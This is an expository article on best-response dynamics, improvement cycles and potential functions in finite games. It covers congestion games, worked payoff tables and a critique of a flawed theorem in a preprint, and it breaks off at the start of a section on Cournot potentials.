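# Best-response dynamics and cycle arguments for the existence of pure equilibria in finite games

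## What is a stable outcome in a finite game, and why might there be none?

In best-response dynamics, players take turns switching to the choice that gives them the highest payoff against the others' current choices. If the process stops, it has reached a pure Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing their choice alone. Some games have no such equilibrium, and much of the theory consists of proving that particular games do. Cycle arguments do this by showing that players who keep improving their payoffs can never return to an earlier combination. If they can't, the process must stop, because a finite game has only finitely many combinations.

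### Players, strategies and payoffs

A finite game has a finite number of players, each with a finite list of strategies. A strategy can be a single act, such as showing heads or tails, or a complete plan for a long contest like chess; either counts as one item on the list. A *profile* consists of one strategy for each player. A payoff function assigns each player a number for every profile, with higher numbers for results that player prefers.

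A little notation saves words. Let s stand for a profile and uᵢ(s) for player i's payoff there. Let s₋ᵢ stand for the choices of everybody except i, so that (x, s₋ᵢ) is the profile that results when player i switches to strategy x and the others stay put. A switch of this sort is a one-player move. It is an *improvement move* if it strictly raises the mover's own payoff, that is, if

uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(s).

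Whether a move is an improvement doesn't depend on how it changes the other players' payoffs. A strategy is a *best response* for player i if none of i's other strategies gives i a higher payoff against s₋ᵢ. Since each player has finitely many strategies, every player has a best response, and may have several that tie. An *equilibrium* (short for pure Nash equilibrium) is a profile from which no player has an improvement move, or equivalently, one in which every player is playing a best response.

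The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual first example. The police question two suspects separately, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet or defect by testifying. Each cell gives the first suspect's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **First defects** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both suspects cooperate, the first can make an improvement move by defecting, which raises their payoff from 6 to 9. The second suspect now gets 0 and can get 1 by defecting too. The moves then stop, because a suspect who went back to cooperating alone would drop from 1 to 0. If only one suspect defects at the start, a single improvement move by the other also leads to mutual defection. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the game.

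It is also a poor result for both players, who would each get 6 instead of 1 if they could change together. It is still an equilibrium, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone. "Stable" has this narrow sense throughout the theory.

### A game with no resting place

Matching Pennies is about as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has no pure equilibrium. Two players, Even and Odd, each show one side of a coin. Even wins a penny from Odd if the sides match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. Even's payoff comes first.

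| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose both players show heads. Odd is losing and gains by switching to tails. Now the coins differ, so Even switches to tails too. The coins match again, so Odd goes back to heads. Even follows, and both players are showing heads again. These four moves pass through all four profiles, and in each one a player gains by switching, so no profile is an equilibrium.

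An *improvement path* is a sequence of profiles in which each follows from the last by one improvement move. An *improvement cycle* is an improvement path that returns to its starting profile, as this one does.

Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player may choose at random among their strategies and cares about the average payoff. The proof applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a continuous map that shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies that would give a higher payoff, but the fixed point need not be a pure profile.

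In Matching Pennies, that point is where both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Against this strategy, heads and tails both give an average payoff of 0, so neither player can gain by changing. The argument does not carry over to pure strategies, because it needs a continuum of probabilities and a finite list of profiles does not provide one. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, gives this as one reason why the pure case is hard, and adds that few known conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a pure equilibrium. Luckraz considers the pure case worth studying because pure equilibria are often easier to interpret and compute, and because in many applications it is implausible that players randomise.

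### The improvement graph

The improvement moves of a game can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each profile and an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player can make that change and strictly gains by it. This is the *improvement graph* of the game. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, call it the preference graph and list half a dozen other names, including "better-response graph", "state graph" and "Nash dynamics".

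The equilibria are exactly the points without outgoing arrows, which graph theorists call sinks. Each outgoing arrow is an improvement move, so a profile has none exactly when no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

When a player is indifferent between two profiles, Biggar and Shames draw arrows in both directions. An equilibrium where some player could switch without losing then has an arrow leading out of it, so the only sinks are the *strict* equilibria, where any player who switched would lose. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2026) draws arrows only for strict gains, so its sinks are exactly the equilibria, even when there are ties.

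For a game with two players and two strategies each, the graph is a square. Its corners are the four profiles, and each side joins two profiles that differ in one player's choice. In Matching Pennies, the four arrows form a cycle, so no corner is a sink.

In a coordination game, by contrast, two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. From the corner (A, B), one arrow leads to (A, A), because the second player can switch to A, and another leads to (B, B), because the first player can switch to B. The corner (B, A) also has arrows to (A, A) and (B, B). No arrow leads out of (A, A) or (B, B), so the game has two equilibria, and which one the players reach from a mismatch depends on who moves first.

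The coordination game also shows why the process lets only one player move at a time. If both players corrected a mismatch at once, (A, B) would become (B, A), then (A, B) again, and play would cycle forever even though the game has two equilibria. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, justifies the restriction by treating time as continuous, so that one can assume no two players switch at the same moment.

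There are sixteen ways to put one arrow on each side of a square, and only the clockwise and anticlockwise rings have no sink. Without a sink, each of the four corners has an arrow leading out. Since there are only four arrows, each corner has exactly one, and the arrows form a ring. Every two-by-two game without a pure equilibrium therefore has the same graph as Matching Pennies, whatever its payoffs. Larger games can lack a pure equilibrium in many more ways, but every finite game without an improvement cycle has a sink in its graph.

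The improvement graph records only whether a player gains or loses by changing strategy alone, not by how much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 9 could be 900 without changing any arrow. Suppose we subtract 8 from a suspect's payoff whenever the *other* suspect cooperates. Mutual cooperation now gives (−2, −2), a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0, and mutual defection still gives (1, 1). Defecting still gains 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the graph is unchanged, but mutual defection now gives both suspects their highest payoff. Biggar and Shames show more generally that, for any profile of any game, one can alter the payoffs to give that profile the highest total without changing the graph. The graph can therefore show whether an equilibrium exists, but not whether it is good for the players.

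### Any better strategy, or only the best

An improving player with three or more strategies may have a choice of improvements. The rule can allow a move to any strategy that pays more than the present one, or it can insist on a best response. An improvement path in which every mover switches to a best response is a *best-response path*. If the graph keeps only the arrows that such paths use, the result is the best-response graph. (Some works also draw moves between best responses that tie. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* treats the graph with those extra arrows as a separate object, under its own name.)

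Both rules give the same equilibria. A player who has an improvement move is not playing a best response, so switching to a best response is also an improvement. Any profile with an outgoing arrow in the larger graph therefore has one in the smaller graph too. When each player has two strategies, the graphs are identical.

A game can have a pure equilibrium that best-response dynamics fails to reach. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies has a third option, standing the coin on its edge. If one player does this and the other shows heads or tails, both get 0. If both do it, both get 1. The new game has exactly one pure equilibrium, with both coins on edge. But if both players start with heads or tails, their best responses cycle through the same four outcomes as in the original game and never reach it.

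If play starts with both players choosing heads, Odd gets −1 and could improve by switching to tails, for +1, or to the edge, for 0. Under the best-response rule, Odd must choose tails, Even must then switch to tails to match, and the two repeat the heads-tails cycle forever. If any improvement is allowed, Odd may choose the edge instead. Against the edge, Even gets 0 from heads or tails and 1 from the edge, so Even can switch to the edge too, and the process stops. Players who always choose a best response therefore stay in the cycle, while players who accept any improvement can leave it but are not guaranteed to. The example also shows that an improvement cycle in one part of a game does not rule out an equilibrium in another.

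Biggar and Shames describe a zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) with the same feature, and they take this as one reason to prefer the larger graph as a model of how play develops. However, the best-response graph has been studied more thoroughly, and researchers have found that its cycles closely track the behaviour of many learning processes in randomly generated games. Fewer arrows can also mean fewer cycles, so a game with some endless improvement paths may have no endless paths under the stricter best-response rule.

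The meaning of "acyclic" depends on the choice of graph. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) calls a game "acyclic" if its best-response graph has no cycle, which is a weaker condition than having no improvement cycle.

### Where the ideas come from

Best-response dynamics are more than a century older than Nash's definition. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French economist Augustin Cournot described two owners of identical springs who supply the same market and take turns adjusting their output, each choosing the most profitable quantity given the other's. The adjustments shrink towards a point where neither owner wants to change, but because quantities vary continuously, the owners approach that point without reaching it. Cournot also saw that both would earn more under an agreement, and that only "a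 formal engagement" could hold them to it, which is the predicament of the two suspects. For finite games, Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973, in which players choose among shared resources and the cost of each resource depends on how many use it, and showed that they always have a pure equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, in a paper written in 1988 and published in 1996, traced such results to a potential, a single function on profiles that rises whenever a player improves. Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) studied players who best-respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. The notion of a weakly acyclic game, where some path leads from every profile to an equilibrium even if other paths cycle, comes from that paper. Milchtaich (1996) gave a natural family of examples in which each player picks one resource and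 players may value the same resource differently. Best-response paths in these games can cycle, but at least one from any starting profile ends at an equilibrium.

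## Why must an endless run of improvements in a finite game repeat itself?

An endless run of improvements must repeat a profile because a finite game has only finitely many. The number of profiles, M, is the product of the players' numbers of strategies. For example, three players with four strategies each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. The argument uses only the fact that M is finite, so the size of the payoffs doesn't matter.

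### The counting argument

1. Start at any profile and let players make improvement moves, one at a time, for as long as somebody has one.
2. Suppose the path reaches M moves. Counting the start, and counting a profile again whenever it comes up again, the path has now visited M + 1 profiles.
3. The game has only M different profiles, so at least one of them came up twice. (Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle: if M + 1 pigeons sit in M holes, some hole holds two.)
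4. Take the stretch of the path between two visits to that profile. It consists of improvement moves, and it begins and ends at the same profile, so it is an improvement cycle.
5. If the game has no improvement cycle, then no path reaches M moves. Every path stops after at most M − 1.
6. A path stops only where no player has an improvement move, that is, at an equilibrium.

Most authors explain this in a sentence or less. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) infers the cycle directly from the finite number of profiles. *The Buck-Passing Game* (2018) states the same argument in terms of graphs: in a finite directed graph without cycles, every path is finite and ends at a sink. Monderer and Shapley gave the conclusion its usual name, the *finite improvement property*, which a game has if every improvement path in it is finite.

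The limit of M − 1 moves can't be lowered without more assumptions about the game, because some games reach it. Suppose we change Matching Pennies so that player 1 always earns more by showing tails, while player 2 still wants the coins to differ. If both start with heads, player 2 switches to tails, player 1 switches to tails, and player 2 switches back to heads. The path then stops, having visited all four profiles in three moves. A game of any size can have a path of M − 1 moves. Suppose all the profiles are listed so that neighbours differ in only one player's strategy (the order an odometer would give if its wheels reversed direction instead of resetting), and every player's payoff is the profile's position in the list. The players can then move up the list one place at a time, although a player could usually gain more by skipping ahead. These examples don't show how long paths get in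 the games that people actually study.

### Cycles in games with and without an equilibrium

Every finite game without an equilibrium has an improvement cycle. Some player has an improvement move at every profile, so a path from any starting profile can always continue, and it must repeat a profile within M moves, where M is the number of profiles. The game also has a best-response cycle, because a path in which every mover plays a best response can stop only at an equilibrium.

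An improvement cycle has at least four moves, the length of the cycle in Matching Pennies. One player moving alone cannot produce a cycle, because that player's payoff would rise at every move while the others' strategies stayed fixed. So at least two players must move, and each needs at least two moves to return to their starting strategy.

The converse is false, because a game with an improvement cycle may also have an equilibrium. An artificial example is Matching Pennies with the extra option of standing the coin on its edge. Milchtaich found the same thing in a simple congestion game where two players each choose one of three resources. The payoffs below fit Milchtaich's conditions. Player 1 gets 3 from resource 1 when alone there and 0 when sharing it, and always gets 2 from resource 2 and 1 from resource 3. Player 2's payoffs are the same with resources 1 and 2 swapped. Rows are player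 1's choices, and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 on 1 | Player 2 on 2 | Player 2 on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 on 1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 on 2** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 on 3** | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

The profiles (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both equilibria. In (1, 2) each player has their favourite resource to themselves. In (2, 1) each would like the other's resource but would have to share it. Now start at (3, 2) and let the players improve a little carelessly:

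(3, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 3) → (1, 3) → (1, 1) → (3, 1) → (3, 2).

Each arrow is a move that raises the moving player's payoff, but not always a best response. In the first move, for example, player 1 switches from resource 3 to resource 2 and raises their payoff from 1 to 2. Switching to resource 1 would have given them 3, and play would have stopped at (1, 2). If both players always choose best responses, they reach an equilibrium within two moves from any profile of this game. More generally, Milchtaich showed that in congestion games of this kind, where each player uses one resource and crowding never helps, an endless best-response path needs at least three players.

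In the game with the coin on its edge, players who chose best responses cycled forever, while players who accepted any gain could escape. Here, best-response play settles, but play that accepts smaller gains may not.

Improvement cycles are common enough that their absence is a strong condition. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, remark that several natural games have an equilibrium but lack the finite improvement property. An improvement cycle is therefore weak evidence against an equilibrium, since it rules out only this particular proof that one exists.

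### Finding the equilibrium

Checking that a game has no improvement cycle shows that an equilibrium exists, but not which strategies belong to it or how many equilibria there are, so the proof is non-constructive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, one can point to mutual defection and check that neither suspect gains by leaving it.

The proof also gives a procedure for finding an equilibrium, which is to start at any strategy profile, let a player who can improve do so, and repeat until no one can. In a finite game without improvement cycles, this always reaches an equilibrium, but the proof only guarantees that it does so within M − 1 moves, where M is the number of profiles. That is hardly better than checking the profiles one by one, which takes at most M checks. Thirty players with two strategies each have 2³⁰ profiles, more than a billion. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed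 Graphs* (2019) contains the same warning, that a finite improvement path guarantees an equilibrium but does not necessarily give an efficient way to compute one.

Which equilibrium the recipe finds depends on the starting profile and, as in the coordination game, on who moves first.

### Potentials and the absence of cycles

A *generalized ordinal potential* is a function P that assigns a number to every profile and rises with every improvement move. It can do anything it likes between profiles that no improvement move connects. (Exact and ordinal potentials are stricter kinds, which track the mover's payoff more closely.) For a finite game, Monderer and Shapley proved that having such a function and having the finite improvement property come to the same thing. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* has a short proof that the following three statements are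 equivalent:

- The game has no improvement cycle.
- The game has a generalized ordinal potential.
- Every improvement path ends.

If there is no cycle, every path ends, by the counting argument. If there is a cycle, the players can repeat it forever, so some path does not end. A potential P rules out cycles, because P would have to rise at every move and still return to its starting value.

What remains is to find a potential for a game about which we know only that it has no cycles. The proof builds one out of the improvement graph. For each profile s, let L(s) be the number of moves in the longest improvement path that starts at s. This number exists, since no path has more than M − 1 moves. Now set

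P(s) = −L(s).

Suppose an improvement move leads from s to t. Adding that move to the front of the longest path from t, which has L(t) moves, gives a path from s with L(t) + 1 moves. So L(s) is at least L(t) + 1, and P = −L is higher at t than at s. P is 0 at the equilibria and negative at every other profile.

Thirty years earlier, Milchtaich had used a function defined by following the arrows backwards instead of forwards. Let R(s) be the number of other profiles from which some improvement path leads to s. Suppose an improvement move leads from s to t. Every profile counted in R(s) can also reach t, by adding that move at the end of its path. None of these profiles is t itself, because a path from t to s would close a cycle, so all of them are counted in R(t). The profile s is also counted in R(t) but not in R(s), so R(t) is at least R(s) + 1.

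In this example game, one player chooses Up or Down and gets the payoff listed first, and the other chooses Left, Centre or Right and gets the second.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

The column player prefers strategies further to the left if the row player is Up, and further to the right if the row player is Down. The row player prefers Up against Left, and Down against Centre or Right. That makes nine possible improvement moves and two equilibria, (Up, Left) and (Down, Right). The longest path has three moves:

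(Up, Right) → (Up, Centre) → (Down, Centre) → (Down, Right).

The column player ends on the strategy they started with. This is not a cycle, because the row player has changed in the meantime and the profile is a new one. The functions take these values:

| Profile | −L: minus the longest path from it | R: other profiles that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| (Up, Right) | −3 | 0 |
| (Down, Left) | −2 | 0 |
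| (Up, Centre) | −2 | 1 |
| (Down, Centre) | −1 | 3 |
| (Up, Left) | 0 | 3 |
| (Down, Right) | 0 | 4 |

Both columns rise along all nine moves, but they rank the profiles differently. Minus the longest path gives the two equilibria the same value, while R ranks (Down, Right) above (Up, Left). R also gives the equilibrium (Up, Left) the same value as (Down, Centre), which is not an equilibrium. No improvement path connects these two profiles, so a generalized ordinal potential may rank them either way. One therefore cannot always compare two equilibria by their potentials, since another potential for the same game may reverse the order.

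There are many other choices. For example, Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination Games on Graphs*, count the improvement paths that end at a profile instead of those that start from it. In the six-profile game this gives 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, in the order of the table, if we include the path with no moves. The count must be finite, which they prove with König's lemma, a result about infinite trees. In a finite game the pigeonhole principle is enough, because a path that never repeats a profile is a list of at most M different profiles, and there are only finitely many such lists.

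These functions prove the equivalence, but they are little help in showing that a particular game has no cycles. Computing L or R requires the whole improvement graph, and with that graph one can look for cycles directly. A potential saves work when one can write it down from the payoff formulas, as Rosenthal did for congestion games, and then check it one move at a time.

The same proof works for best-response paths if one keeps only the arrows that are best responses. Milchtaich's two-player congestion game therefore has a function that rises with every best response, although no function rises with every improvement.

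### What finiteness does

Suppose a single player names any whole number and receives that number as their payoff. The game has no improvement cycle, because the player's payoff rises at every move, and the number itself is a generalized ordinal potential. The game has no equilibrium, because the player can always name a bigger number. Two of the three statements in the equivalence theorem therefore hold, but the third, that every improvement path ends, fails. The counting argument doesn't work here because the player never runs out of profiles.

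Improvements can go on forever even when payoffs are limited. Suppose a player starts at n = 1 and receives 1 − 1/n for naming the number n. Naming a bigger number always raises the payoff, which never reaches 1, so the player never stops. Cournot's spring owners can also keep improving forever, but they approach an equilibrium, whereas this game has none.

Ignoring tiny gains does help in this second game. *The Buck-Passing Game* defines an ε-improvement path as one where each mover gains at least a fixed amount ε. If ε is 0.1, the player makes fewer than ten moves, because their payoff starts at 0, rises by at least 0.1 each time, and never reaches 1. They stop at some number that is 10 or more, where switching to any other number would gain them less than 0.1, so the result is only an approximate equilibrium. The argument also requires that payoffs have an upper limit, because a player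 whose payoff is the number itself gains at least 1 with every move and never stops.

Economists often use games with infinitely many strategies, such as prices or quantities. *Cournot tatonnement and potentials* (Kukushkin, 2014) reviews what can replace finiteness in such games. Suppose the strategy sets are compact (for numbers, this means closed and bounded, like all the quantities from 0 to 100) and the players' preferences are continuous enough. Then the absence of improvement cycles ensures an equilibrium, and improvement moves can reach it, though perhaps only approximately. The absence of *best-response* cycles does not ensure one, even in a two-player game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. In finite games, either condition is enough.

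Finiteness also lets the equivalence theorem use a numerical potential. Kukushkin defines a potential as an ordering of the profiles in which every best response leads upwards, with no numbers attached. Such an ordering exists exactly when there are no best-response cycles, whether or not the game is finite. One can always turn the ordering into numbers in a finite game, as L and R do for improvement moves, but not always in an infinite one. Kukushkin sees no evidence that numbers have anything to do with how the players move.

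### What moving one at a time does

The improvement graph of the coordination game has no cycle, yet players who both correct a mismatch at once alternate between (A, B) and (B, A) forever. The counting argument still shows that play must repeat a profile, since there are only four. But the repeated stretch isn't an improvement cycle, because the step from (A, B) to (B, A) changes both players' strategies and so isn't an arrow of the improvement graph. Each player expects their payoff to rise from 0 to 1, assuming the other will stay put, but both get 0 again.

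A little randomness breaks the deadlock. Suppose each player who would gain by switching does so independently with probability one half in each round. At a mismatch, there is a one-half chance that exactly one player switches, which makes the letters match and ends play. The chance that they are still mismatched after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

The argument also works when several players move at once, as long as each of them gains from the combined change. Apt and colleagues study games in which a group may change strategies together if every member is better off in the resulting profile. They prove the equivalence theorem for these moves as well. If no sequence of group moves forms a cycle, then every path ends at a *strong equilibrium*, a profile that no group of players can leave to the benefit of all its members. The two players stuck between (A, B) and (B, A) do not gain from their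 combined change, so the result does not cover their moves.

But allowing group moves adds arrows to the graph and may create cycles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, single moves always end at mutual defection. If the two suspects can also move together, they go from mutual defection, which gives them 1 each, to mutual cooperation, which gives them 6 each. Either one then gains by defecting, the other follows, and they are back where they began, so no outcome is a strong equilibrium.

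Each move must also strictly increase the moving player's payoff. If switches that bring no gain counted as moves, a player with two equally good strategies could alternate between them forever, even when no player could gain by leaving either profile.

### A theorem that fails

Theorem 6.2 in the July 2026 version of Luckraz's preprint uses a condition that looks like the absence of cycles but isn't. Luckraz adds up all the players' payoffs at each profile and assumes that no two profiles have the same total. He also assumes that, at each profile, the profitable best-response moves away from it either all raise the total or all lower it. The theorem is that every such game has a pure equilibrium.

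Take two players who each show heads or tails, with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | 0, 5 | 3, 4 |

The two players' payoffs total 1 and 3 in the top row and 5 and 7 in the bottom row, so all four totals differ. If both players show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails (from 0 to 1). Player 1 then gains by switching to tails (from 2 to 3), player 2 by going back to heads (from 4 to 5), and player 1 by going back to heads (from 0 to 1). These are the same profitable moves as in Matching Pennies. Exactly one player has a profitable move at each profile, so all the profitable moves from that profile shift the total the same way. The game therefore meets Luckraz's conditions but has no pure equilibrium.

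Luckraz's proof goes wrong where Luckraz infers, from a condition on single profiles, that the total must either rise at every step of a path or fall at every step. The condition allows the total to rise on leaving one profile and fall on leaving the next. In this cycle, the total goes from 1 to 3 to 7 to 5 and back to 1.

To repair the condition, we can require that profitable best responses either raise the total at every profile or lower it at every profile. If they all raise it, the total rises along every best-response path, so no such path can return to a profile it has left. If they all lower it, the total falls along every such path, and the same conclusion follows. The assumption that all the totals differ is then unnecessary. The repaired condition is no harder to check, since one still looks at the same moves and sees whether each raises or lowers the total.

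The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the repaired condition in the downward direction, since every profitable move lowers the total, from 12 at mutual cooperation to 9 at a lone defection and from 9 to 2 at mutual defection. The game with Up and Down meets it in the upward direction. These two games also show that a corollary of Luckraz's needs correcting. It says that any profile with the highest total, and any with the lowest, is an equilibrium. With the repair, the profile with the highest total is an equilibrium if profitable moves raise the total, and the profile with the lowest is an equilibrium if they lower it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total, but either suspect gains by defecting from it. In the coin game above, no equilibrium has the highest or the lowest total.

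A later theorem in the preprint has the same kind of flaw on a larger scale. Luckraz takes a function on profiles for each player and supposes that for every profitable move there are non-negative weights, with a positive weight on the mover's function, such that the weighted sum of the functions rises at that move. The weights may differ from move to move. Luckraz concludes that the game has a pure equilibrium. But every finite game meets this condition, because the functions can be the players' own payoffs, with a weight of 1 on the mover and 0 on everybody else at each move. The theorem would therefore imply that every finite game has a pure equilibrium, which is false.

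The proof adds up the weights from all the profitable moves and uses the sum as a single set of weights for the whole game. In Matching Pennies there are four profitable moves, two by each player, so each player gets a weight of 2. Twice Even's payoff plus twice Odd's payoff is 0 at every profile, so it does not rise at any move. Adding the weights works only if the weights chosen for one move don't lower the weighted sum of payoffs at another, which is close to what the proof is meant to establish. Luckraz sees this problem when each player has one fixed set of weights, and notes that cycles can then occur unless a common set of weights exists. But fixed weights are a special case of weights that may vary from move to move, so the cycles that Luckraz allows contradict the proof's conclusion that no improvement path can go on for ever.

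## How does a number that rises with every improvement rule out cycles?

A potential rises with every improvement move, so a sequence of improvements can never return it to an earlier value. Rosenthal found a potential for congestion games that one can write down from the rules of the game, without drawing the improvement graph.

### Congestion games and Rosenthal's function

A *congestion game* has a finite list of resources, and each strategy is a set of them. If the resources are roads, a strategy is a route. Each resource r has a cost cᵣ(k) that depends only on the number k of players who use it, and each of those k players pays that cost. A player's total cost is the sum over the resources in their set. Players want a low number here instead of a high one, so an improvement move is a change that lowers the mover's cost. (If a player's payoff is minus their cost, the earlier definitions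 apply unchanged.)

Costs in a congestion game can fall as more players choose the same resource. Choosing a taxi is a congestion game, for example, and two people who share one each pay less than someone who rides alone.

Let nᵣ(s) be the number of players who use resource r in profile s. Rosenthal's function is

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ(s))].

A road with three drivers contributes three terms to Φ: the cost per driver when there is one driver, when there are two, and when there are three. If the players arrived one at a time, Φ would be the sum of each player's cost on arrival. It leaves out whatever later arrivals add to the costs of the players already there.

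When player i switches from one set of resources to another, Φ changes by exactly as much as player i's cost does.

1. Resources that are in both sets, or in neither, keep the same number of users. Their terms in Φ stay the same, and so does what i pays for them.
2. A resource that i leaves goes from nᵣ users to nᵣ − 1. Φ loses the term cᵣ(nᵣ), which is what i was paying there.
3. A resource that i joins goes from nᵣ users to nᵣ + 1. Φ gains the term cᵣ(nᵣ + 1), which is what i now pays there.

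Adding these up shows that Φ changes by i's new cost minus i's old cost. Since an improvement lowers the mover's cost, it lowers Φ by the same amount. No improvement path can therefore return to a profile it has left, so every path ends at an equilibrium. The potentials in the last section rise with each improvement, as −Φ does here.

We can also prove that an equilibrium exists without using paths. Because there are finitely many profiles, some profile has the lowest value of Φ. An improvement move from that profile would lower Φ further, which is impossible, so the profile is an equilibrium.

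The proof works because the k-th term of the sum is the same whichever player is the k-th to arrive. If a lorry counted as two cars, the order of arrival would matter and Φ would no longer be well defined. The proof also fails when players value the same resource differently. Milchtaich's game with three resources has two such players and a six-move improvement cycle, so no function can rise with every improvement in that game.

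### Four drivers and two roads

Four drivers each choose between road A, where the delay is 3k minutes if k drivers use it, and road B, where the delay is always 10 minutes. Since the drivers are interchangeable, Φ depends only on how many take road A.

| Drivers on A | Delay on A | Φ | Total delay of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 + 30 = 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 + 6 + 20 = 29 | 32 |
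| 3 | 9 | 3 + 6 + 9 + 10 = 28 | 37 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 30 | 48 |

Suppose everybody starts on B. The first driver to switch cuts their delay from 10 minutes to 3, the second from 10 to 6, and the third from 10 to 9. Φ falls by exactly these gains of 7, 4 and 1, from 40 to 33, then 29, then 28. Switching would raise the fourth driver's delay from 10 minutes to 12, so they stay on B and the process stops with three drivers on A.

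As drivers switch to A one at a time, their total delay goes from 40 minutes to 33, 32 and then 37. It is lowest with two drivers on A, but the drivers don't stop there, because either of the two still on B can save a minute by switching. That switch delays each of the two drivers already on A by 3 more minutes, so the group loses 5 minutes overall. Φ still falls by one minute, because its change reflects only the switching driver's saving. Φ therefore does not measure the common good, even though the players behave as if they were jointly minimising it.

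### Equilibria that do not minimise the function

In the four-driver game, every equilibrium has the lowest value of Φ. This isn't true in general. Rosenthal gave a two-player counterexample, and the following game is another.

Two drivers have to cross a river by the east bridge or the west bridge. A bridge takes 1 minute for a driver alone on it and 3 minutes each for two. The first driver lives beside the east bridge and needs an extra minute to reach the west one, and the second driver lives beside the west bridge and needs an extra minute to reach the east one. (The two approach roads are resources as well, each with a single possible user.)

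If each driver uses the bridge beside their own home, each trip takes 1 minute, Φ is 2, and neither driver can do better. If each uses the far bridge, each trip takes 2 minutes, one for the approach and one for the bridge. A driver who switched back alone would share the near bridge and take 3 minutes, so this is also an equilibrium, with Φ at 4. If both use the same bridge, Φ is 5 and either driver can improve by switching. The equilibrium they reach depends on who switches first. If both are on the east bridge and the driver who lives beside it leaves, each ends up on their far bridge, where Φ is 4 and neither can lower it by switching alone.

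So the equilibria are the profiles from which no single player can lower Φ. They include the profiles where Φ is lowest, and may include others.

### Four strengths of potential

When a player switches strategies, −Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The proof that improvement paths end needs much less than this, and the literature distinguishes four kinds of potential by how closely the number P must follow the mover's payoff.

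| Kind | What must hold whenever player i alone moves from s to t | A game with this kind but none stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = P(t) − P(s) | (this is the strongest kind) |
| Weighted | uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = wᵢ (P(t) − P(s)), with one positive number wᵢ for each player | Prisoner's Dilemma with one suspect's payoffs doubled |
| Ordinal | P rises exactly when i gains | Prisoner's Dilemma with a 1 changed to a 2 |
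| Generalized ordinal | P rises whenever i gains | some games with ties |

Each kind of potential in the table is also a potential of every kind below it, but Ewerhart (2017) points out in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* that none of these implications can be reversed. A finite game has a generalized ordinal potential if and only if it has no improvement cycle.

The Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section has an exact potential P, which is 0 at mutual cooperation, 3 at each outcome with one defector, and 4 at mutual defection. A player who switches to defection gains 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and P rises by the same amounts.

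If we double all of the second suspect's payoffs, as though they came in a currency worth half as much, the second suspect gains 6 and 2 where P rises by 3 and 1. P is no longer an exact potential, but it is still a weighted potential with weights 1 and 2. Weighted potentials allow for players who measure their payoffs in different units.

The third example comes from Yildiz's lecture slides *Potential Games* (2024). Each suspect gets 5 if both cooperate. A lone defector gets 6 and the other suspect 0, and mutual defection gives the first suspect 1 and the second 2. Defecting always raises a suspect's payoff, so the number of defectors is an ordinal potential. No weighted potential P exists. Going from mutual cooperation to mutual defection would have to raise P by 1/w₁ + 2/w₂ if the first suspect defects first, and by 1/w₁ + 1/w₂ if the second does. Both routes connect the same two profiles,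 so these totals would have to be equal, but they differ by 1/w₂.

An exact potential is unique up to a constant, because any two change by the same amount at every one-player move, and such moves connect all profiles. All exact potentials for a game therefore rank its equilibria the same way, whereas generalized ordinal potentials may rank them differently. However, the ranking may not match the players' interests. In one case of a game from Yildiz, two players each decide whether to invest. Each gets 0.4 if both invest, a lone investor gets −0.6, and a player who doesn't invest gets 0. Both investing and neither investing are equilibria. The exact potential is 0.4 when both invest, 0 when one does and 0.6 when neither does, so it is highest at the equilibrium that is worse for both players.

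### A product for Cournot's springs

Monderer and Shapley's example of an ordinal potential comes from Cournot's market. Suppose n firms produce the same good at a cost of c per unit. Firm i chooses a positive quantity qᵢ, and the price F(Q) depends on the total quantity Q. The firm's profit is qᵢ(F(Q) − c). The potential is

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × (F(Q) − c).

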